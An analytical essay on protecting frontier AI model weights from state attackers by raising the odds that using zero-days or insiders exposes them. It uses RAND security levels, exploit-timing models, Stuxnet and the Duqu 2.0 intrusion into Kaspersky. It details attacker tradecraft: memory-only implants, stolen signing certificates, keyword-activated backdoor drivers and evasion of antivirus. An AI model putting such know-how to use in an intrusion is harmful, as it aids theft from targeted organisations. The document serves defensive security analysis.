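# Making State Attackers Burn Zero-Days, Agents and Stealth to Rob AI Labs

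## What it means to burn a capability, and how it applies to AI labs

Intelligence services break into computers with secret tools and through people they have secretly recruited. Both are most useful while the other side doesn't know about them. To burn such a capability is to lose it by using it. Somebody detects the tool or the agent and fixes the weakness or guards against it, so the service cannot rely on it again. The companies that build the most advanced AI models, called AI labs here, now hold something that a rival state might burn such capabilities to get. A lab may not be able to keep a top intelligence service out, but it may still be able to make the service burn capabilities it would rather keep.

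The main target in an AI lab is the model weights, the learned numbers that hold an AI model's abilities. The American research institute RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, gives two reasons for guarding them before anything else. First, the weights contain the results of the whole training process, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and needs only computers to run the model and a description of its structure, which the weights may reveal. Second, the files can run to terabytes, so a lab has a better chance of noticing or blocking a copy than of stopping the leak of a design that an engineer can memorize. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could also remove a stolen model's safeguards and distribute it at scale.

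### How using a tool can destroy it

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about or has not fixed, so called because the maker has had zero days to respond. A zero-day exploit is working code that uses the flaw. Modern phones and servers have several layers of defence, so one exploit is seldom enough, and attackers combine several into a chain. The first might run the attacker's code inside a web browser, the next break out of the browser's confinement, and the last take over the operating system. If the makers fix any one of those flaws, the chain stops working until the attacker finds a replacement. Once the chain has succeeded, the intruder usually installs an implant, which is spying software that stays on the machine, copies data and receives further commands.

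Other routes rely on people. An insider is someone with legitimate access who works for the attacker. RAND lists five human routes: bribing or persuading an employee, extortion, getting a candidate hired, pressuring the organisation as a whole, and exploiting access the organisation has approved.

Suppose an intelligence service has an exploit chain that works against a common brand of mail server, and uses it to read the mail of thirty ministries and companies. It then uses the same chain against an AI lab whose security staff are watching closely. One of them notices the mail server starting a program it has never started before, and saves a copy of the server's memory. That copy contains the exploit, or enough of it to reconstruct the flaw. The lab sends it to the server's maker, which issues a patch, and security companies write rules that detect both the exploit and the implant. Administrators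 at the thirty earlier victims install the patch and run the rules over their logs, and some discover that an intruder has been in their systems for two years.

One detection at the lab has then deprived the service of a tool, some of its access at places unrelated to AI, and possibly its anonymity. Attribution means working out who carried out an intrusion, and public attribution means announcing it. A defender that never names the attacker still keeps what it learned about the service's methods, which is its counterintelligence yield.

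An exposed exploit is often only partly burned. Many organisations patch late, so it can keep working against them for a long time. RAND counts attacks on software with an available patch as a separate route to stealing model weights. The exploit stops working first against careful targets, which are likely to be the ones the intelligence service had most trouble reaching.

### The argument in five premises

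The case for making a state pay has five steps, and evidence could overturn any of them.

1. Hardening closes the cheap routes, such as stolen passwords, unpatched software and badly configured servers. Penetration tests, outside security ratings and actual break-ins show whether a given lab has closed them.
2. The routes that stay open consume something scarce: an unknown flaw, a well-placed person, or the chance of staying unseen. The price of exploits bears on this, and so does the rate at which people, and now AI models, find new flaws, because a thing in plentiful supply costs little to lose.
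3. Using a scarce capability against a watchful target risks losing it. The test is how often victims detect such operations, how soon, and whether they recover the exploit or see only that something happened.
4. The loss hurts the state at its other targets. This holds only if the state uses the same tools in many places, so the telling cases are those in which one discovery led investigators to victims elsewhere.
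5. The state therefore either holds the capability back, or spends it and teaches the defender something. Here the evidence is what states did after exposure: whether they stopped, built new tools or carried on as before.

A state's restraint is very hard to observe, because a break-in it decided against leaves no trace. The absence of known thefts is therefore about equally consistent with successful deterrence, undetected theft and lack of interest.

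A state can also benefit from a lab's work without stealing the weights. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that staff take secrets with them when they move between companies, and that a rival can train its own model on the outputs of a lab's model, which is known as distillation. Neither uses up a zero-day, so at best the argument applies only to the weights, and much of what a lab knows will get out in other ways.

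### Five classes of attacker and five levels of defence

How difficult a route is depends on the attacker. RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and the labs to sort attackers into five classes by the money, people, expertise, infrastructure and prior access behind an operation. It also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at a given level can probably defeat attackers of the class with the same number.

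*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the top class of attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public. They work for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, with a state's infrastructure and decades of accumulated access.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of the defences |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, software updates, access logs |
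| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, logs of every sensitive interaction, rewards for outsiders who report flaws |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access to weights, interfaces that resist copying, two independent security layers, decoys that reveal intruders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies, which can mount more than 100 a year | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on the rate of output, logs with hardware protection |
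| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No connection to outside networks, in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues |

The same service can belong to either of the top two classes, depending on how much it puts into an operation. According to RAND, even the most advanced states mount operations of the highest class infrequently. So a lab that defeats routine state intrusions forces the service to decide whether the lab is worth one of these operations.

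RAND counts 38 routes to the weights, in nine groups. They range from guessing passwords to military takeover, and include wiretaps, armed break-ins and a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. By the experts' scores, eight of the 38 are probably infeasible for the three lower classes of attacker but feasible for a state. The experts agreed fairly well about what criminals can do but much less about what states can do. They were especially divided over side-channel attacks, which pick up secrets from a machine's physical by-products, such as its electromagnetic emissions, and over "direct access to zero-days at scale". An attacker with that access has a supply of unknown flaws, while a lesser attacker has to find them one by one. The idea of burning depends heavily on this second dispute, because a service with a deep stock of flaws has much less to fear from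 losing one.

These scores also assume that the victim is an average technology company at SL1, and they already account for the attacker's willingness to go ahead given what it would have to spend and risk. They are a fair guide to what a state would try against a soft target, but little help in predicting how it would treat a hardened, watchful lab.

### What reuse does to the price

A state builds its tools and infrastructure once and uses them many times, so one more attack costs it far less than the full price. RAND gives the example of a Chrome exploit that costs $500,000 to buy or develop, and warns against estimates that would treat a chain of several such exploits as enough to deter most attackers. If a state uses a $500,000 exploit on fifty targets, it spends $10,000 on each, and attacking one more costs little beyond the operators' time.

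As a point about money, this is right. But reuse is also the reason that a loss hurts. Suppose the service expects to use the exploit fifty more times, at targets of roughly equal value, and an attack on the lab carries a one-in-ten chance of exposing it. The expected loss is then

$$0.1 \times 50 = 5$$

future uses, whatever the exploit cost to build. With a one-in-a-hundred chance the expected loss is half a use, and the service would hardly hesitate. (Those numbers are made up; the trade-off also has a proper formal model.) An exploit that a state will use only once more, or that it expects the maker to fix next month anyway, has almost no price of this kind.

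States have plenty of other targets. RAND cites a 2013 Washington Post report that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. That count doesn't show how many of the operations shared tools, and discovering a tool in one operation would expose others only if they used it too.

The chance of detection is the defender's weaker point. According to RAND, most intrusions by state-grade groups go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. An attack can still burn a tool without becoming public, since the victim may privately tell the software's maker. But this record gives an intelligence service good reason to expect that it won't be caught, and a lab that wants to change that expectation has to be much better at detecting intrusions than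 the usual victim.

### Whether theft can cost more than rebuilding

Some people, whom Brundage half-jokingly calls "security doomers", think that no one can protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth it. Brundage concedes a lot to them. An attacker has many ways in and needs to succeed only once. Chinese hackers stole millions of security-clearance applications from the US Office of Personnel Management. Iran went to great lengths to secure its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, but Israel and the United States still sabotaged it with Stuxnet, an attack that reportedly cost around a billion dollars. RAND's list of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security includes American intelligence agencies.

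Brundage's answer is for labs to defend fewer things and focus on model weights. Algorithmic ideas fit into a sentence or two, and protecting most of them would probably cost too much. Weights are easier to protect because a model with a trillion parameters fills a few terabytes, almost nobody at a lab needs direct access to the file to use the model, and engineers can limit how fast data leaves the building. Brundage thinks that with good hardware and software, labs can keep models widely useful while making the cost of stealing them "much greater than the costs of recreating them". The precedents offered are nuclear weapons, which have to be ready for use but have not been stolen, and the private keys that secure websites rely on.

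The speed limit deserves a calculation, because it connects Brundage's proposal to stealth. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion parameters take up two terabytes. Through a connection limited to 200 kilobytes a second (a figure chosen for illustration) that takes

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{2 \times 10^{5}\ \text{bytes per second}} = 10^{7}\ \text{seconds},$$

or nearly four months, and only if the thief fills the whole connection and crowds out legitimate traffic. An exploit chain that gets an intruder in for an afternoon is no longer enough. The intruder has to stay hidden for a season.

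It is less clear whether stealing a model can be made to cost more than rebuilding it. Brundage expects training runs to cost more than Stuxnet did, if they don't already, and takes this as a reason to protect weights. That expense also gives states a reason to steal them, and it means defences must make theft even more expensive. A state that cannot get enough advanced chips may be unable to rebuild the model soon at any price.

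The argument from burning is that a state will weigh a theft against what else it could do with the same capability. An intelligence service might value a set of model weights at a billion dollars and still not risk stealing them with the exploit chain it uses to read a rival's military email. It would be less reluctant if governments came to see frontier models as their rivals' most important secret.

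### An attempt to specify the highest level

RAND's top level sets the goal of a system that can withstand the best attackers' most important operations. Thiergart and colleagues, writing for the SL5 Task Force, try to turn that goal into requirements. The task force is a non-profit founded in March 2025 that works with engineers from the labs, government security specialists and data-centre operators. The preliminary draft of their standard, version 0.1 from March 2026, concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and trained staff. The aim is that by 2028 or 2029 a lab could switch to this level within six months of deciding to.

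In the draft, the lab's most sensitive network has no connection to any outside network. Inside it, the weights sit in "Weight Enclaves", each within a single building, where only signed and tested code may run. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to hold even if the other protections fail, and staff must carry any larger transfer on encrypted physical media. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers. People enter the most sensitive areas in pairs, and two people must approve critical operations on the models.

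Many of these measures increase the number of scarce things an attacker needs at once. The attacker needs flaws in both suppliers' encryption devices, and two recruited employees to approve a transfer. Even with all of these, the attacker faces the bandwidth limit, and each additional flaw or recruit is one more thing that can go wrong where someone may notice.

The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in training data, and whether encryption can secure long-distance links against a state. If encryption can't, training one model across several sites may become impractical. Current AI chips also fall short. Some protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor, and commercial designs don't account for physical attacks. So the draft claims only that an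 SL5 system "could plausibly thwart" a top state's priority operations.

### Where the labs stood in December 2026

No leading lab was close to that. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, 2026). The rating came from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the story. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, told the paper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Rosen thinks improving would require isolating systems from outside networks, tightening supply chains and restricting what employees can access (Mehta, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026). Those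 measures could also slow model development.

Anthropic disputed the characterisation and said that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair complaint about precision, since an outsider can miss both effective controls and holes. It makes little difference to the main point, because the company acknowledges the same upper limit. According to Faisal, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, described sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel zero-day chains as "out of scope" for its current safeguards and added that no frontier developer met that bar.

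Anthropic had drawn the same line before. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its policy for the security standard it calls ASL-3, which covers state-sponsored programmes only where they use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques" and excludes "novel attack chains". The excluded attacks are almost exactly the ones that the argument about burning capabilities concerns. If Anthropic meets its own standard, a state already needs a novel attack chain or a capable insider to steal the weights. A state with either would probably succeed, and its losses would depend on whether anyone noticed. A level-3 rating is a poor guide to whether anyone would, because RAND's levels grade a lab on stopping attackers. Some of RAND's level-3 measures, such as decoys, anomaly detection and frequent searches for intruders, would nonetheless help a lab detect an attacker it could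 not stop.

A break-in in September 2026 raises doubt about the more basic condition, that the easy routes are closed. Researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, used Anthropic's model Claude to help them get into OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They were working within a bug-hunting programme, Rao noted in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026), and getting into a company's systems is far short of copying its weights. But if three people with a commercial AI model can get through a lab's outer defences, a state can do the same without burning a valuable capability.

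## When an exploit is worth spending

Suppose a lab has closed the easy routes, but an intelligence service holds an exploit that would still get in. The service can use it now, or save it for something more important and risk someone else finding the flaw in the meantime. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) gives a short model of this choice. The model is written from the attacker's point of view, but defenders can also use it to estimate how high the stakes must be before an attacker uses an unknown flaw. It covers any means of getting into a target's computers, including an insider.

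### The model

Time runs in periods of about a year. In each period the attacker sees what a use would be worth at that moment and decides whether to go ahead. The quantities are:

- $s$, the stakes: what a use is worth now. The attacker knows the present stakes, but only the odds of various future ones.
- $S$, stealth: the probability that the exploit still works next period if the attacker uses it now.
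- $P$, persistence: the same probability if the attacker does not use it now.
- $w$, the discount: at $w = 0.9$, a gain next year counts for 90% of the same gain today.
- $T$, the threshold: the lowest stakes at which the attacker acts.
- $G(T)$, the average gain on the occasions when the attacker acts. If the stakes are the roll of a die and the threshold is 5, it is 5.5.
- $V$, the value of owning the exploit.

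These fit together as

$$V = \Pr(s \ge T)\,\big(G(T) + wSV\big) + \big(1 - \Pr(s \ge T)\big)\,wPV.$$

If the stakes reach the threshold, the attacker collects $G(T)$ on average and has probability $S$ of still holding an exploit worth $V$ next period. If they don't, it collects nothing and keeps the exploit with probability $P$. Solving for $V$ gives

$$V = \frac{\Pr(s \ge T)\,G(T)}{(1 - wP) + \Pr(s \ge T)\,w(P - S)}.$$

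Axelrod and Iliev calculate $V$ for each possible threshold and take the highest. The same threshold follows from looking at a single decision. Using the exploit now yields $s + wSV$, and holding it yields $wPV$, so the attacker should use it if

$$s > w(P - S)V.$$

The right side is the price of burning, a term that does not come from Axelrod and Iliev. $P - S$ is the extra chance of losing the exploit by using it, and $wV$ is what the exploit would have been worth next period.

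Now let the stakes be a die roll from 1 to 6, with $w = 0.9$ and $P = 0.8$. An ordinary exploit has a stealth of 0.4, so using it halves its chance of surviving the year. The best threshold turns out to be 3. The attacker then acts on four rolls in six and gains 4.5 on average, which makes

$$V = \frac{\tfrac{4}{6} \times 4.5}{0.28 + \tfrac{4}{6} \times 0.36} = 5.77.$$

Using the exploit now loses $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 5.77 = 2.08$ in expected future value, so the attacker waits when the stakes are 1 or 2 and uses it when they are higher. With a stealth of 0.7, the exploit is worth 9.46, the loss falls to 0.85, and the attacker should use it every time. Higher persistence favors waiting, because an unused exploit is more likely to still work later. If stealth is always half of persistence, the best threshold rises from 1 when persistence is 0.1 to 4 when it is 1.

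Axelrod and Iliev cite research in which the average zero-day attack lasted 312 days. If the risk of exposure is the same every day, that implies a stealth of about 0.3 over a year. They also report that other people independently rediscovered 3–5% of the flaws found in Chrome and Firefox over three years, which would put persistence close to 1.

### The price at a hardened lab

An exploit's stealth depends on the target as well as the exploit itself, and Axelrod and Iliev expect it to be lower against a well-protected target. Their worked examples, however, give each exploit a single stealth value. Suppose a state mostly uses its exploit on ordinary targets, then gets a chance to use it on a far more watchful AI lab. The value $V$ still comes from the ordinary targets, and only the stealth of this one use changes. The last two columns below extend the model to this case, which Axelrod and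 Iliev did not calculate.

| Exploit | Stealth elsewhere | Value $V$ | Price elsewhere | Price at a lab where stealth is 0.2 | Price at a lab certain to expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.4 | 5.77 | 2.08 | 3.12 | 4.15 |
| Very stealthy | 0.7 | 9.46 | 0.85 | 5.11 | 6.81 |

An attacker stands to lose much more by using the better exploit against the same lab, because that exploit is worth more at other targets. The lab has no control over how much the attacker wants to keep an exploit, but it can change how likely it is to expose one.

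A lab whose weights are worth 5 or 6 cannot protect itself from an ordinary exploit in this way, because the attacker loses only 4.15 even if exposure is certain. The lab has to make ordinary exploits fail outright, for example by requiring an attacker to use several at once, before watchfulness can help much. Otherwise, a service that owns both kinds would use the ordinary one.

The lab can do better against the very stealthy exploit, but only if it is extremely good at exposing it. At stakes of 6, the attacker holds back only if the lab would expose the exploit on roughly 88% of uses or more. Noticing strange traffic would not count as exposure unless the lab also recovered the exploit.

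### Where the assumptions matter

An attacker that can replace an exploit loses at most the cost of the replacement. If that cost is equivalent to 2 on the die's scale, detection can't raise the attacker's loss above 2. But replacing an exploit is less predictable than a price list suggests. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes how a team can search for months without finding a suitable bug, find one that doesn't combine into a reliable exploit, or build an exploit that the target's protections stop. AI models may be shortening the search for bugs.

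The model also treats each use of an exploit as a single payoff. This fits the theft of weights better than a wiretap, because a thief keeps the weights even if the lab later discovers the theft, while a wiretap yields nothing after the victim removes it. Catching the thief before the copy is complete therefore matters more to the lab than catching them afterward. If a limit on outgoing data gives the lab an even chance of interrupting the theft, stakes of 6 are worth only 3 to the attacker in expectation, slightly less than the 3.12 needed to justify risking even the ordinary exploit.

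The table compares the theft with leaving the exploit idle. But a service already using its very stealthy exploit elsewhere that year has a 30% chance of losing it anyway. If the theft is certain to expose the exploit, the loss is then $0.9 \times 0.7 \times 9.46 = 5.96$. This is just below the top stakes, so the attack goes ahead, and protection against the best exploits is fragile even in theory.

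The die is probably the least realistic part of the model. The stakes in major international events are far higher than in routine ones, so Axelrod and Iliev also consider stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Rare large prizes make an attacker more patient. With the other numbers unchanged, the very stealthy exploit is now worth 29.4. An attacker certain to be exposed would lose 21.2 by using it, and so would pass over weights worth 16 but go after weights worth 32. The decision therefore depends heavily on whether a state regards a frontier model as the biggest prize it is likely to see or as something it would give up to keep an exploit for a war.

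### Adding the cost of blame

An attacker risks political fallout as well as the loss of its exploit. Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge that fallout belongs in the estimate of gains, but their formula has no separate term for it and so doesn't make it more likely as stealth falls. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017), which Axelrod co-wrote, models an attacker that may or may not be vulnerable to blame and a victim that may or may not know which. In this model, a vulnerable attacker facing a victim confident enough to blame it should attack only if the gain exceeds the loss from blame. An attacker that blame cannot hurt should always attack, however good the victim is at tracing it.

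An attacker may be invulnerable because the victim has no fitting response. Edwards and colleagues give the example of industrial secrets. The United States may have more worth stealing than China or North Korea does, so the threat to steal something back is a weak deterrent. The same would apply to model weights as long as the victim's country has the better models.

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, put losses directly into the timing decision. They object that "stakes" are too vague to measure, that officials in a polarised setting will call every situation high-stakes, and that a model without losses encourages early and frequent attacks. Their example of a loss is the diplomatic damage after Germany discovered that someone, allegedly the United States, had bugged Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. They drop the threshold and ask on which date $\tau$ the attacker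 should act:

$$V(\tau) = P^{\tau}w^{\tau}G(\tau) + \sum_{t>\tau} w^{t}\Big(E[G(t)]\,S^{t-\tau} + E[L(t)]\,(1 - S^{t-\tau})\Big).$$

The first term is the gain on the day of the attack, discounted for the chance that the exploit doesn't survive until then. In each later period, the attacker either stays hidden and gains $G(t)$ again, or has been found and takes the loss $L(t)$, a negative number.

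Paulson and Griffin prove that if gains and losses are constant or shrink steadily, the attacker should act at once or never. When they are constant, waiting brings no better opportunity, so there is no reason to delay a worthwhile attack. Axelrod and Iliev had also concluded that an attacker facing constant stakes should act as soon as possible. Paulson and Griffin add that it should never act if the eventual losses outweigh everything it would gain.

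They also let the gain drift up and down at random, and find that the size of the swings can change the best date. This version is less convincing because they simulate each path over ten steps and then pick the date that did best, which no agency could have known in advance. The formula also makes waiting look safer than it is, because it applies the exploit's persistence only to the first term, although an exploit that stopped working before the attack could produce no later gains or losses either.

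### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, is the main test case for both models. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) showed that it contained two attacks on the plant's centrifuges. The first took over the system that isolates failing machines and tried to raise the gas pressure inside them. Someone uploaded a copy to the malware-scanning site VirusTotal in 2007, and no antivirus company understood what it was. The second attack was much simpler and changed the speed of the rotors.

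Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) covers the later versions, which exploited four unpatched Windows flaws and used two stolen digital certificates to make their files look legitimate. The computers that programmed the plant's controllers were mostly not on a network, so the worm had to copy itself from machine to machine and travel on USB sticks. It reached about 100,000 computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran. VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian security company, reported it in June 2010.

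Axelrod and Iliev read the use of Stuxnet as a rational decision to act early. The stakes were high, because delaying Iran's nuclear programme was worth more before it could build a weapon than after. Stealth was good, and they rated persistence low because the worm depended on four separate flaws. They estimate that it disabled 1,000 of 5,000 centrifuges and delayed the programme by about six months. Langner is more cautious about the damage, since no outsider knows how many controllers the worm infected and the plant's problems in 2009 could have had other causes.

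Symantec's timeline doesn't fit the low-persistence reading well. Other malware was already using one of the four flaws, in Windows shortcut files, in November 2008. A security magazine published details of a second, in the printer software, in April 2009. Microsoft had patched neither by March 2010, when Stuxnet began using the shortcut flaw. VirusBlokAda found the worm about three months later, and Microsoft fixed the shortcut flaw in August. That flaw had therefore gone unpatched for at least 16 months after other malware began using it, and for another five after Stuxnet did. This looks more like high persistence and low stealth, a combination that favors waiting unless the stakes are very high, as they may have been here.

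Langner also suspects that the attackers no longer cared much about detection by the second attack, because they had relaxed their secrecy so much since the first. Once exposed, they lost the four flaws and both certificates. The exposure also revealed their earlier pressure attack, which nobody would ever have discovered without the cruder one, according to The Langner Group's *Langner's final Stuxnet analysis comes with surprises* (2013). Symantec suggests that the attackers may have accepted infections elsewhere as necessary for reaching their target, and that they had probably finished the initial attack before anyone found them.

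An AI lab that isolates its weights could force attackers to make a similar trade. If their tool has to spread by itself to cross the gap between networks, more people have a chance to find it.

Stuxnet is famous because it spread beyond its target, so it is a poor guide to how long sabotage tools last. In 2026 researchers at the security company SentinelOne identified fast16, a sabotage tool at least five years older. Its driver does not run on Windows 7 or later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Identify Fast16 Sabotage Malware That Pre-Dates Stuxnet*, so an ordinary upgrade would have disabled it without anyone detecting it.

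### Routine espionage

China's everyday spying is harder to explain with a model that rewards patience. Axelrod and Iliev describe it as only moderately stealthy against watchful targets and often discovered, yet it went on for years at fairly low stakes. They suggest that the Chinese military may have expected either that its tools would soon become useless anyway or that they would have high stealth against at least some victims, a few of which took years to notice.

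Paulson and Griffin test the first explanation by setting persistence to 0.8 and then to 0.2. The change makes little difference in their random version, where immediate use is almost never best, and they suggest that China may have faced very uncertain future gains. But persistence enters only one term of their formula, so the test can't rule the explanation out. In their constant version, immediate use is best with a gain of 5, a loss of 1 and a stealth of 0.5. If the loss is 1.2 instead, the best choice is never to attack, and no agency could estimate its diplomatic losses that precisely.

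In a University of Kent blog post, Eerke Boiten made the related complaint that the original model's case studies never give the variables values, so they never apply the formula. Boiten still found the concepts useful, and the one case that Axelrod and Iliev call a mistake supports this view. In 2010 China cut off exports of rare-earth metals while Japan was holding the captain of a Chinese trawler. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. For a fairly minor dispute, China had given up leverage that could have lasted for years, and one can see without numbers that this was a large loss.

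The second explanation of Chinese espionage is more encouraging for a lab. If the spies chose their tools according to how closely each victim was watching, they could keep using an exploit against careless companies for years without risking it on a lab that would probably detect it.

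## Two state intrusions into Kaspersky, Duqu 2.0 and Operation Triangulation

Attackers with a state's resources used unpatched flaws against Kaspersky twice within ten years. The Moscow company sells antivirus software and employs some of the best-known hunters of state malware. It caught both operations and published what it found. An intelligence service that chose its tools by how closely each victim was watching would keep its best ones away from Kaspersky.

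Kaspersky is probably the closest past parallel to a hardened AI lab. It holds research that intelligence services want, it monitors its own network, and its staff can take apart any malware they find. They can report the flaws it exploits to the software's maker and teach Kaspersky's products to recognise the malware on customers' machines. Kaspersky had about 400 million customers in 2017, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *How Israel caught Russian hackers scouring the world for U.S. secrets* (2017), a reprint of a New York Times story. An AI lab would need outside help to damage an attacker's tools as much. If states avoid any target for fear of burning a tool, they should have avoided Kaspersky.

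State hackers had broken into security companies before. Dark Reading's *Duqu 2.0 Attack On Kaspersky Lab Opens Chilling New Chapter* cites RSA in 2011 and Bit9 in 2013, where the intruders, allegedly Chinese, wanted a way into the companies' customers. The Kaspersky intruders in 2014 wanted the company's own research, which Vikram Thakur of Symantec called unprecedented. That makes the case more like a theft of model weights, where the intruders want the lab's own work.

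### How Duqu 2.0 got in and stayed in

Duqu is a family of spying malware that CrySyS Lab, a research group in Budapest, discovered in 2011. It resembles Stuxnet closely enough that researchers suspect the two share authors. Its operators dropped out of sight in 2012. Dark Reading reports that they began a new campaign in autumn 2013 and reached Kaspersky the following year.

Kaspersky Lab's *The Duqu 2.0 Technical Details* (2015) traces the break-in to an employee in one of the company's smaller Asia-Pacific offices. Kaspersky suspects the attackers sent that person a tailored phishing email. The employee's computer had all the latest patches, so the email or a page it linked to probably carried a zero-day exploit. Kaspersky never recovered the exploit. The best candidate is one for a flaw in how Windows handled fonts, which let a Word document take over the kernel, the core of the operating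 system, in one step.

To move from that computer to the rest of the network, the intruders appear to have used a second flaw, which let them turn an ordinary user's account into an administrator account for the whole Windows network. Kaspersky has no copy of this exploit either, and inferred its use from log entries that match Microsoft's description of such an attack. As administrators, the intruders could send malware to other computers as Windows Installer packages, the format that real administrators use to install software remotely. They installed a small backdoor on most machines and, on a few, an 18-megabyte spying platform with plugins for stealing passwords, taking screenshots, copying documents and mapping the network. Kaspersky counted more than 100 variants of these plugins.

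The third flaw, in the Windows kernel, was the only one Microsoft had not patched when Kaspersky found the intrusion. Its exploit worked on every version of Windows from XP to 8.1. 64-bit Windows blocks unsigned drivers, but the exploit loaded one anyway. That driver altered Kaspersky's antivirus program in memory so that the program treated the malware as a trusted part of itself.

Almost all of this malware existed only in the computers' memory. Restarting a machine removed it, but the machine was then reinfected from other servers, which the intruders had chosen because those servers rarely restarted. Kaspersky thinks the purpose was stealth. Security products are good at spotting odd files on a disk, and investigators can copy a disk to study later, but evidence in memory disappears when the machine is switched off.

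A power failure across the whole company would have wiped out the infection. To guard against this, the intruders put drivers on a few machines connected directly to the internet. When a driver received a secret keyword, such as "romanian.antihacker", it let the sender into the internal network through a connection disguised as ordinary encrypted web traffic. On 64-bit Windows such a driver needs a valid signature. Kaspersky Lab's *The Duqu 2.0 persistence module* reports that the driver the company found was signed with a certificate belonging to Hon Hai, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer better known as Foxconn. The intruders had probably stolen the certificate.

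The attackers also tried to stop one discovery from leading to others. They changed the encryption, compression and file names for each victim, so that an antivirus company that found one infection could not simply search for identical files elsewhere. If this works, an intelligence service can use a tool on a watchful target without endangering its other operations, and the fourth premise of the argument from burning no longer holds.

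### What exposure cost the attacker

Kaspersky discovered the intrusion in early spring 2015, while testing a prototype of a product for detecting this sort of attack. According to Kaspersky Lab's *Duqu is back* (2015), the prototype showed signs of an intruder on the company's own network. Engadget (2015) adds that the stolen certificate helped expose the intruders, because Foxconn certificates are so rare that an engineer noticed it.

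Virus Bulletin's *Duqu 2.0 found to target security company* (2015) describes how the intruders realised what was happening when Kaspersky started disconnecting critical systems, and wiped the first victim's mailbox and browsing history. So one of the best-equipped victims in the world recovered only one exploit out of a probable three. The loss hardly mattered, because Microsoft had already patched the other two flaws Kaspersky suspected. If the first of those had still been secret, the attackers could have used it again. A lab that wants to burn an intruder's tools has to save the evidence before it alerts the intruder.

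The intruders were after Kaspersky's new products, including a secure operating system and the system that caught them. They were also interested in its ongoing investigations. The New York Times names two, into hacking groups that the industry links to the American National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart GCHQ. The intruders ignored sales, marketing and legal staff.

Kaspersky found other victims despite the changed files. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Kaspersky Lab Says Cyberattack Targeted Iran Talks Venue* (2015) reports infections at three European hotels that had hosted the nuclear negotiations with Iran. The attackers also targeted an event for the 70th anniversary of the liberation of Auschwitz, which many foreign dignitaries attended. Kaspersky estimated that there were fewer than 100 victims in total. They included telecom operators and an equipment maker, which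 Symantec believed were infected as a way to monitor other people's communications. Discovery at one careful target therefore put the rest of the campaign at risk, as the argument from burning predicts.

Eugene Kaspersky, the company's founder, wrote that the attackers had "lost a very expensive technologically-advanced framework" that had taken years to develop. That is true, but some of the individual losses were smaller than they sound.

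*Cybersecurity firm says spying campaign targeted Iran talks* (Dilanian, 2015) put the black-market price of a flaw like the one used in the kernel exploit at up to $300,000. The earliest copy of the exploit that Kaspersky recovered dates from 6 July 2014, and Microsoft patched the flaw 338 days later, on 9 June 2015. The exploit does not seem to have had an unusually short life compared with the 312-day average that Axelrod and Iliev cite, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The attackers might also have been able to buy another exploit. They had forged the dates on their other modules but left the real ones on this one, which made Kaspersky wonder whether they got it from somebody else.

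The certificate would have been useful for even less time. The copy Kaspersky published shows an expiry date of 25 August 2015, so the attackers lost only a few months of using it to sign new drivers. Kaspersky had never seen the attackers use the same certificate twice and feared that they had others in reserve.

The platform was harder to replace. Kaspersky had recognised it as a new version of Duqu partly because both versions logged the same errors with the same code numbers, and concluded that the developers must have had the original source code. A third version built on that code would risk being recognised in the same way. The attackers probably also lost access to other victims. Eugene Kaspersky thought it highly likely that they had withdrawn from other networks after the discovery, although one of the company's researchers told Dark Reading that Duqu 2.0 was still active.

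The attackers drew little blame. The malware contained false clues pointing to Chinese and Romanian hackers, and Kaspersky recognized them as false but did not name a culprit. Its analysts had noticed in 2011 that the group seemed to work less on Fridays and not at all on Saturdays. Dilanian noted that former American intelligence officials told the Wall Street Journal that Israel was responsible. Israel's deputy foreign minister said there was "no basis" for such reports, according to Global Voices (2015). Eugene Kaspersky spoke more openly two years later. Kahan (2017), in *Israel Exposed Russian Hack into U.S. Intelligence, the New York Times Reports*, quotes a description of the intruders as people who wrote from right to left and "had offices North of Tel-Aviv".

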